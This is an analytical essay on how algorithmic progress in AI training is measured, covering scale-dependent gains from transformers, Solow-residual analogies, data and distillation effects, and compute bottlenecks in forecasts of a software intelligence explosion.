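The low figure from Ho and colleagues (9.6× in the later version of their paper) follows largely from the form of their equation, in which a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. That reduction is equivalent to multiplying compute by 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and by 7.2 at 10²⁵, so the gain barely grows over a thousandfold increase in compute. If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, the extra improvement can only appear in the equation as general progress over time, and the 7.2× figure excludes it.

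The two translation figures show how much the measured gain depends on the older system chosen for comparison. The 61× includes everything that changed in the three years between the two systems, while the gain is 9× against a system one year older than the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 61× (which they give as 60×) to Ho and colleagues, who were quoting Hernandez and Brown.

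The 352× estimate is so high mainly because it describes a much larger training run. At 2017 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77×, not far from the translation result. They also cite Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the gain depends on scale, no single number is correct for the transformer, although a disagreement between estimates at the same scale would still need explaining.

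### How well the evidence holds up

The largest runs in the LSTM comparison used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so estimating the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP requires extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. The lines fit the measured points very well, but this does not show that they stay straight beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If only the exponent changes, which also shifts the losses in the measured range, the gain ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, so the evidence for which changes mattered is much stronger than the evidence for how much they were worth.

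Anson Ho, who led the eight-month estimate, called the extrapolation heroic in an article for Epoch AI. He suggests repeating the experiment with more compute. That seems clearly worthwhile, since the paper's final runs took only three days on eight V100s, an old type of chip.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. To make the comparison fairer, they removed dropout, a technique for preventing overfitting, because the LSTM did better without it, and they checked that a two-layer LSTM was worse than a one-layer one. But they acknowledge that unusually good settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. They give the example of plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought was much worse than Adam for transformers until a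 later study found settings that nearly closed the gap. The LSTM may also have been held back because its training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. On the other hand, 128 tokens is very short by modern standards, and Ho and colleagues note that longer passages may favour transformers.

The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is probably too low, and it may not be constant. Forethought cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20× gain at only 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT group's forum post announcing the paper, says many comparisons underestimate the gain because they train both kinds of model on the same amount of text for each parameter used, when a mixture-of-experts model needs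 considerably more than a dense one. If this is right, the paper understates how much of the progress depends on scale.

The experiments don't cover post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally to learn from its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Scale dependence also can't explain every recent improvement. Ho points out that AI capabilities rose in the year before his early 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause.

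### Growth that depends on the reference recipe

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which old recipe analysts compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains mixture-of-experts transformers and never changes its recipe, while its compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1× a year. Compared with an LSTM, its models become about 63% more efficient each year. Compared with a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth is zero.

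The gain over an LSTM grows as compute to the power β/α − 1, which is about 0.33 for the Retro Transformer's exponent. Compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, which is where the 63% comes from. The dense transformer has the same exponent as the mixture-of-experts model by assumption, so the power is zero and the gain from mixture-of-experts doesn't grow with compute. If that gain does grow with scale, as the studies Forethought cites suggest, its growth rate would be above zero too.

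An analyst could therefore measure fast and steady algorithmic progress at a company that had stopped improving its recipe. In this example, the 63% growth would not help a forecaster predict how much next year's recipe will improve on this year's.

### Who gets credit for the growth

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of their method. He imagines that the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If the whole field switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, the method would still show an extra tenfold improvement over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year. Byrnes roughly estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures, optimizers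 and similar changes have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. His estimate excludes better data and techniques for handling long texts.

One commenter doubted that the method would lead to this mistake. Ho and colleagues used many models of different years and sizes, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. Byrnes replied that he was saying only that the procedure's odd properties make its result easy to misunderstand, not that anyone had made a mistake.

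The commenter is right in principle, but the data are probably too weak for this to work. Compute and release date rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and Whitfill's selection bias is a further problem. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula also gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so it can't represent a transformer advantage that grows with scale. When they refitted the formula without any transformers, they got a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as before. That would count against Byrnes if it were reliable, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so it is almost no evidence either way.

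Ho largely accepts the point about scale, and Ho and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that their extrapolation ignores scale dependence. They also wrote that their 7.2× estimate might understate the transformer's value if the transformer is also a convenient way to use large amounts of compute productively. On this view, the growing gain is a real benefit of the original discovery, because later spending on compute would have achieved much less without the transformer.

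The figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much is at stake. Their 88% is the share of the two scale-dependent changes, and it is easy to misread as the share that came from growing compute. The transformer was already worth about 77× at 2017 compute levels, so only the rise from 77× to 352× came from later growth:

| Part of the 3,360× | Factor | Share in logarithms |
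|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, at 2017 compute | 77× | 53% |
| Growth of that gain by 2023 | 4.6× | 19% |
| Correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

About a fifth of the total therefore appeared without anyone changing the recipe. Counting only the years after 2017 removes the first row and raises that share to about 40%. Another 35% or so is the Chinchilla correction, which people had to discover but which would have been worth almost nothing if training runs had stayed at their 2017 size.

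Both sides can accept this table. A developer who had stuck with LSTMs would have needed an additional 4.6× compute by 2023, so the gain is real. But no researcher discovered it between 2017 and 2023, so it does not belong in an estimate of how fast researchers were making discoveries in those years. The candidates for any credit are the transformer's inventors and the companies that paid for the larger runs, and neither could have produced the gain without the other.

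An argument from Forethought somewhat weakens the inventors' claim. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a very bad implementation would by then have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin, perhaps 100× compared with 1,000× for a good one (the numbers are illustrative). A larger gain is easier to notice and takes less skill to find, so somebody else would probably have found the transformer before long. The same reasoning applies to the Chinchilla correction, which Byrnes says people found fairly soon after it started to matter.

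### Comparing recipes at last year's compute

The question matters for the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and repeatedly improve their own recipes, becoming better researchers each time, with little or no growth in hardware. If past progress depended on growing compute, progress might slow in such a scenario. One commenter on the MIT group's announcement concluded that an explosion is unlikely, or at least would be slow. Another drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if two changes to how models scale produced nearly all of the progress, nobody knows what a third would do. Forethought thinks the finding could move a forecast in either direction.

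Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence counts against an explosion but argues that the effect is small. Many models of the scenario depend on a number called r, which forecasters often estimate as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

The model predicts an explosion if r is high enough. Counting the benefits of larger training runs as algorithmic progress overstates the numerator of r, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

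Davidson illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. There are two ways to calculate the year's efficiency gain:

| | Usual calculation | Davidson's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute given to the 2026 recipe | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 recipe would need to match it | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | about 3.3× | 2.5× |

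The proposal runs the new recipe on only last year's compute, so the gain excludes any benefit from the larger budget. This is closer to the conditions of a software intelligence explosion, in which a new recipe would have to run on roughly the same compute as the previous one.

In this example, the usual calculation overstates the gain by about a third. The error would be far larger if the company compared its 2026 model with a recipe from many years earlier, because compute would have grown much more. Davidson thinks that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small. The derivation supports the point about distortion, because the overstatement depends on how much the exponent changed between the two recipes and how much compute grew in the same period, and both are smaller over a shorter interval. If both change steadily and the company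 measures three times a year instead of once, the error in each measurement is about a ninth as large in logarithms. The three errors add up to a third of the original, so the yearly overstatement falls from 33% to about 10%.

Frequent measurement also excludes the growth that Byrnes objects to. Once a company has adopted the transformer, every later comparison is between two transformer recipes, so it leaves out the architecture's growing lead over the LSTM. A company measuring this way would have recorded a gain of around 77× from the transformer in 2017 and no further gain from it after that.

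Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check his guess. Even if he is right, that would not fix the public estimates for language models, which use models released over many years and often take a very old recipe as the reference.

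## What the residual includes and what it misses

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1950s, when they tried to work out how much economic growth came from having more workers and machines. Robert Solow gave the method its standard form, which starts with the growth of output and subtracts what the extra capital and labour would explain:

residual = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

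The Solow residual is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital or to workers. Many economists treat it as a measure of technological progress.

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had done a similar calculation a few months before Solow. Between the 1870s and the years around 1950, American output per person rose to 3.97 times its old level. Hours worked per person fell slightly and capital per person roughly tripled. The two inputs combined, with labour weighted three times as heavily as capital, rose by only 14%:

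rise in productivity = 3.97 / 1.14 ≈ 3.48

residual's share = ln 3.48 / ln 3.97 ≈ 90%

Abramovitz called the remaining 90% of growth "some sort of measure of our ignorance" rather than attributing it all to technology, because economists knew little about why productivity rises.

Effective compute has the same structure:

| | Economic growth | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | output | effective compute, inferred from performance |
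| Measured inputs | capital and labour | training compute |
| Residual | productivity | compute-equivalent gain |
| Inputs that simple accounts leave out | education, health, research | expert-written data, larger models used as teachers, experiment compute |

The parallel is closest for estimates from the historical record, which define the gain as any improvement not explained by compute. Retraining a model with an old recipe measures the gain directly, but the result still combines the effects of every difference between the old recipe and the new one.

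Economists later shrank their residual by measuring more inputs. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, describes how Edward Denison did this for US growth between 1929 and 1982. The crude residual was 83% of the growth in labour productivity, but it fell to 44% once Denison estimated the effects of education, larger-scale production and the movement of workers out of farming. In AI, the obvious input to separate out is training data, which most estimates count as part of the recipe.

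### Crossing old models with new data

In September 2026, experimenters trained models with old and new recipes on old and new text. They chose one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

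The experimenters used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and kept the tokenizer and passage length the same throughout. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss on the training text would not have been a fair measure, because some collections are easier to predict than others.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data-side changes of those six years produced a gain of 12.0× and the model-side changes a gain of 3.7×. The experimenters describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. The fairer comparison is between their logarithms:

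data's share = ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) ≈ 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 66%

On this scale, data contributed about twice as much as the model.

Even the 66% assumes that the two gains multiply, which would make the newest model on the newest data 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair. The experimenters also measured that combined gain directly and found 1.57× a year:

1.57⁶ ≈ 15

This is only a third of 44. The error bar on the yearly rate, 1.49× to 1.65×, corresponds to a total of 11× to 20×, so it is far too small to explain the difference.

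The shortfall is hard to reconcile with the experimenters' conclusion that model and data gains are mostly independent. They base this conclusion on the finding that a model effect plus a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. But those are benchmark scores at about a third of the maximum compute, and a fit that is good overall can still be poor for the combination of the newest model and the newest data.

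If the separate gains from new data and the new model are both measured from the 2019 pair, the Shapley method can divide the 15× between them. New data is worth 12.0× if added before the new model and about 4.1× if added after it. The new model is worth 3.7× if added first but only 1.25× if added second. Averaging the logarithms of each one's two values attributes 72% of the gain to data and 28% to the model. Counting data as a separate input would therefore remove about two-thirds of the residual or slightly more, a larger cut than Denison's.

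The split depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, one of the newer collections, did much worse than OpenWebText. It includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which probably do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might have ranked the Pile above OpenWebText.

Data's share probably depends on scale too. Gopher used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest models in this experiment. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large model has capacity to spare for mediocre text, and very strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. Data's share could therefore be lower at the frontier, especially if some model-side changes only help on large runs. The experimenters also tuned each recipe's settings only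 partially, so the model gain is less certain than its error bar implies.

### Is most progress data progress?

The broader evidence that data matters comes from what developers buy and what they train on. Epoch AI points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

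A comparison of two model families also suggests that data matters more than architecture. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. Qwen3's training text included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 may be better at recalling obscure web content, which benchmarks don't test. The comparison is not controlled, because Qwen3 was also trained on much more text.

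In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is more sceptical. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens in training, many of them repeats from a small collection. Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This is a gain of 3× to 4×, and the same comparison for the smallest GPT-2 gives about 10×. Better text may not account for all of either gain, because Karpathy also avoided the repetition and chose a better ratio of text to model size. Gundlach suspects that quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a gain of 2× to 4×. OpenAI might have obtained much of the rest by collecting more text of the same kind. Gundlach finds better data a more convincing explanation for progress on specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

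Better text also cannot explain every estimate of algorithmic progress. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* that it only slightly improves loss on a fixed set of test articles, which Ho and colleagues used to estimate progress of about 3× a year. Their formula assigns nearly all of that progress to its data term, but the term would show the same gain per token whether the text improved or the model learned faster from the same text. Epoch AI also notes that some studies still find very fast progress when they try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

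### Who deserves credit for better data

The case for counting data work as research is strongest for filtering. Someone has to invent a test for useful text, train small models to check that the test works, and apply it to billions of pages. Others can reuse the method, and all the knowledge in the filtered text was already on the web.

When a company pays experts to write training examples, much of the value comes from the experts' skill. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). An AI that learns from these examples gets better at finance because the bankers were already good at it. Researchers choose what to ask for and how to train on it, but the skill itself is a purchased input, much like the schooling that early growth accounts left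 in the residual. Forethought expects this source to become less useful once AI systems surpass the best humans, because they will then need better examples than people can supply.

Distillation brings in an uncounted input of compute, because the efficiency figure usually includes the training of the small model (the student) but not of the larger one it learns from (the teacher). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Suppose that BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT took 3. If one ignores the small loss of capability, the gain is

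student only: 100 / 3 ≈ 33

student and teacher: 100 / 103 ≈ 0.97

If we count the training of both models, distillation saved nothing with the first student. It saves more when many students share a teacher. With ten students, each accounts for 13 units and the gain is 7.7×, and with a hundred the gain is 25×. A developer who distills another company's model gets the full 33× gain, but only because that company has already paid to train the teacher.

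Distillation can also make progress look continuous when the method has stopped improving. Byrnes imagines one developer who distils an older Claude model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another who distils a newer and better Claude into a student with 40 billion. If the two students score the same, the second is much cheaper to run, although both developers used the same technique. The difference comes from the better teacher, which may have come from more compute. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason that the price of a given level of performance falls about 3× a year.

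Some data is hard to separate from the algorithm that produced it. A commenter on the essay cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its own algorithm generated its training data, so the commenter would count better synthetic data of this kind as algorithmic progress.

### Retraining GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2 is a good case for seeing what goes into an efficiency figure, because people keep finding cheaper ways to match it. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, describes nanochat, a training program of about 1,000 lines. The model it trains beats GPT-2's overall score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of $73:

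total fall in cost = 43,000 / 73 ≈ 590

yearly fall = 590^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

Karpathy rounds the total to 600× and credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without dividing it among them. Byrnes suggests a division:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Model-side changes, such as a new optimizer | 5× | 25% |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5× | 14% |
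| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 100% |

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar rises 30% a year, which compounds to about 6× over seven years. The other three are guesses that make the product come to 600, and Byrnes did not check them in detail. A large factor for data is at least plausible. In March 2026, switching to a different text collection cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

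The 600× fall in cost is much larger than the compute-equivalent gain, because only the model and data factors in this breakdown reduce the number of operations needed. Together they come to 40×, or about 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× a year for cost. The model-side factor alone is about 1.26× a year, close to the 1.24× that the experimenters measured when they crossed old and new recipes, but the 1.26× is a guess, so the agreement is weak evidence.

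Gundlach makes a separate estimate for the period up to 2024, when Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672. The original cost was about $50,000, so the cost fell 74-fold. Hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation and Karpathy used roughly a third as many operations, which leaves a factor of 2.25 for better use of the chips. Gundlach warns that the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four, which is enough to account for the entire 2.25. The two hardware estimates also disagree, at 6× over seven years and 11× over five. Replacing the 6× in Byrnes's table with 11× would lower the product of the other factors from 100× to about 55×.

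Other estimates for GPT-2-level models differ even more, because they include different things. Gundlach also analyses a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible on a fixed training text. The results imply a gain of about 30× between 2019 and 2026. Including gains from better text and better use of it raises the estimate to around 300×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold over the same period, and attributes the whole fall to algorithmic progress.

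### Counting better use of the chips twice

Training software never gets the full theoretical speed out of a chip. The fraction it achieves is the utilization, and it tends to drop when a company adds chips, because they spend more time exchanging data. Byrnes imagines a company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, until its engineers bring it back up to 60%. Suppose that the company doubled its number of chips:

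| | Theoretical speed | Utilization | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chips | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Twice as many chips | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| After the engineers' improvements | 200 | 60% | 120 |

The engineers raised the actual speed from 80 to 120, so the company might record a 1.5× efficiency gain. An analyst who multiplies that gain by the doubling of compute already recorded gets a threefold improvement, but the actual speed only doubled, from 60 to 120. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double-counting inflates Amodei's guess of about 4× a year.

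The analyst can avoid the error by leaving out the 1.5×, but then the engineers appear to have contributed nothing, even though without them the company would have got only a third more speed from doubling its chips.

Published utilization rates suggest that a lot of work goes unrecorded in this way. A commenter on Byrnes's essay lists 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Keeping 32,000 chips about as busy as one was a considerable achievement, but an outsider would see little improvement in efficiency over those six years.

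### Work that makes larger runs possible

Researchers also do a lot of work that a count of operations misses. Gundlach calls methods such as FlashAttention and better ways of dividing work among chips "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing," because they let developers train models that would otherwise be impractical.

One such problem is keeping a long run stable. If the gradients suddenly become very large, the weights jump, the loss spikes, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, using an optimizer with a built-in safeguard. On a small run that would have stayed stable anyway, the safeguard would show a gain of about 1×, meaning no improvement.

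Parallel training is similar. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide the parameters and the text among thousands of chips and synchronize them. The training run would be impossible without this work, even though it does not reduce the number of operations.

FlashAttention computes a transformer's comparisons between tokens in small blocks, so the chip spends less time moving data in and out of its main memory. According to Byrnes, the original version apparently made some training runs three times as fast. It does roughly the same arithmetic as standard attention, so its compute-equivalent gain is close to 1×.

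Some methods for handling long texts can look like a step backward. In the original transformer, memory needs rise so steeply with passage length that, beyond a fairly low limit, the chips would sit almost idle. Multi-query attention made longer passages practical in 2019, but the model performed somewhat worse at any given length. Later variants recovered most of the loss. An analyst who tested the 2019 method only on short passages could find a gain below 1×, even though the method helped make possible models that process very long documents.

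Efficiency figures also miss methods that give models new abilities, such as working with images. Estimates based on pre-training loss leave out post-training too.

### Upper bound, lower bound or neither

Economists found that growth accounting can credit an input with progress that made the input more useful. In Abramovitz's figures for the United States, output per hour of work grew 1.06% a year from 1855 to 1890. Growth accounting attributes 0.70 percentage points of this to additional capital and 0.36 to everything else, which leaves little room for technology in a period of rapid industrialization. Abramovitz argues that the new technology could raise output only if businesses invested heavily in machinery, and that much of this investment would not have been worthwhile without the technology. Growth accounting credits the result to capital because it treats the two sources of growth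 as independent.

The residual also misses software that lets a company train on many more chips, since the extra chips count as compute. The size of this omission depends on how far the company could have expanded with its old software. Suppose that its training compute grows tenfold in a year and its measured efficiency gain is 4×. Purchased data and a teacher model whose compute isn't counted supply a factor of 2, and the researchers' own recipe changes supply the other 2. If the old software could have handled only a threefold increase in compute, the improved software contributes a further factor of 10/3, and the researchers' total contribution is about 6.7×, which is more than the measured 4×. If the old software could have handled an eightfold increase, their total contribution is only 2.5×, which is less than the measured gain.

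The residual can overstate or understate what researchers contribute. It is closer to an upper bound on how much compute their model-side changes save on a run that the old software could also have completed, because better data and hidden compute usually inflate it, and work that only makes larger runs possible is irrelevant to that saving. To estimate the whole contribution, an analyst would also need to know how large a run last year's software could have handled, which companies rarely have a reason to find out.

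## People, experiments and AI systems in the search for recipes

Researchers rarely know in advance which recipe changes will work. They train small models with and without a change, repeat the test on larger models if it seems to help, and drop it if it doesn't. A better recipe therefore comes from both people's work and experiment compute, which is the compute used to test recipes rather than to train the released model.

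Experiments use most of the compute at some companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI's final training runs used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, which here means any training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Studies of Chinese companies and of the OLMo 3 models found similar ratios. These findings make it harder to share Pope's doubt that OpenAI used as much compute to tune GPT-4's recipe as it did for the final run, although You's estimate covers a later year and all of the company's experiments rather than the tuning of one model.

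### Research effort and its returns

Economists usually combine the two inputs into a single quantity, research effort. In the simplest version, labour has a weight s between 0 and 1, and experiment compute has the rest:

effort = labour^s × (experiment compute)^(1 − s)

growth of effort = s × growth of labour + (1 − s) × growth of experiment compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a doubling counts as ln 2. Dividing the growth of recipe efficiency by the growth of effort gives the returns to research, or r in Davidson's argument. This is the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles, so if r is 0.5, effort must double twice for efficiency to double once.

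Behind r is an assumption about how discoveries happen, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write in roughly this form:

growth of efficiency = constant × effort^λ × efficiency^(φ − 1)

The exponent λ is below 1 if people working in parallel make one another less productive. The exponent φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Efficiency can then grow at a steady rate only if effort grows just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. That requires λ × (growth of effort) = (1 − φ) × (growth of efficiency), so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, equals λ/(1 − φ).

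Suppose that a company doubles its research staff in a year, quadruples its experiment compute, and makes its recipes three times as efficient. The credit for the tripling depends on s:

| Weight of labour, s | Growth of effort | r | Labour's share of the credit | Gain credited to the extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.32 | 67% | 2.1× |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 33% | 1.4× |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 11% | 1.1× |

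The company's records would look the same in every row, so without knowing s, an analyst can't tell whether the new staff doubled the efficiency of the recipes or barely affected it.

Even if s is known, the calculation credits labour only for its growth. If the company had hired nobody that year, labour would get no credit, although the existing staff would have thought of every experiment. This is Lewontin's problem again, because effort in this formula is zero if either labour or compute is zero.

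One way to estimate s is to look at spending. A company that wants the most progress for its money will shift its budget between staff and compute until an extra dollar brings the same progress from either. In this model, each input's share of spending equals its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models, which would put s at about one third. This is a rough guide, because that cost includes the final training run, and because a company's spending reflects its beliefs about its inputs, which may be wrong.

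For r, the same paper assumes that staff and compute have each grown about threefold a year. Effort then also triples, whatever the weights, and Ho and colleagues' efficiency gain of 3× a year gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

With Ho's later guess of 10× a year, r would be 2.1. Davidson's correction for growing compute would lower either figure. Neither calculation includes purchased data as a separate input.

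### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula's fixed weights are an assumption about how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. If a company hired ten times as many researchers without adding compute, they might design better experiments and need fewer of them, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists measure this substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. The formula with fixed weights is the case where σ is exactly 1.

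When labour and compute start with equal weight, multiplying labour by ten while holding compute fixed raises research effort 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their data set has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and combines headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute.

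The model was fitted in two versions. One uses raw compute as the input, and the other uses the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because the largest models grew so fast.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
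| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The raw-compute version therefore implies that researchers can easily replace compute, while the other version implies that they can hardly replace it. Whitfill and Wu consider the results within each version qualitatively similar across these checks. That somewhat overstates how consistent the raw-compute results are, because the estimate drops to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when compute prices are calculated differently (although with a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could also be 1).

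The weakest input is experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024 and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine dollars on research compute for every one on training compute that year. Part of this 27-fold gap may come from different definitions, since much experimental work consists of training. A wrong ratio would not bias σ if it was wrong by the same factor everywhere. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

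The constant ratio also weakens their main argument for the near-frontier version. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control should leave σ unchanged, but σ collapses. However, their experiment compute is training compute divided by three. Any error in the training figures therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and the control would absorb that error even if raw compute were the right input. The same overlap partly explains why the near-frontier version fits so closely, accounting for 98% of the variation.

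### Two readings of the compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu's results matter most for the debate about a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so r would have to be above 3 if that weight were one third. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort, and an explosion could happen only if progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

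People who expect a bottleneck argue that someone eventually has to test an idea near the scale where developers will use it. The findings on scale-dependent recipes support them, because a small experiment can miss a change that is valuable only in large runs. The 90% estimate also fits this view, since a company would hardly spend so much on experiments if clever staff could do without them. But the estimate doesn't prove it, because companies would also buy a lot of compute if it were an excellent substitute for expensive researchers.

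People who doubt the bottleneck point out that researchers can choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a team that can extrapolate reliably from experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale can run a thousand times as many. A fixed ability to extrapolate does not change σ, but if AI systems became better at extrapolating than people are, they could learn more from the same compute.

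*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that history may be a poor guide here. Researchers may have found recipes that suit large runs because growing compute made such recipes worth finding. With fixed compute, they would have reason to look for recipes that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

More data of the same kind would probably not settle this. Companies expanded staff, experiments and training runs together, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. Rising productivity among researchers could also increase both their wages and the compute each of them uses, which would look in the data as if companies were substituting compute for labour. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for experiments in their 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*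 describes one in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so the paper suggests using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If they expected hardly any more progress from doubling either one alone but a lot more from doubling both, that would suggest the two inputs are strong complements.

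### The NanoGPT speedrun

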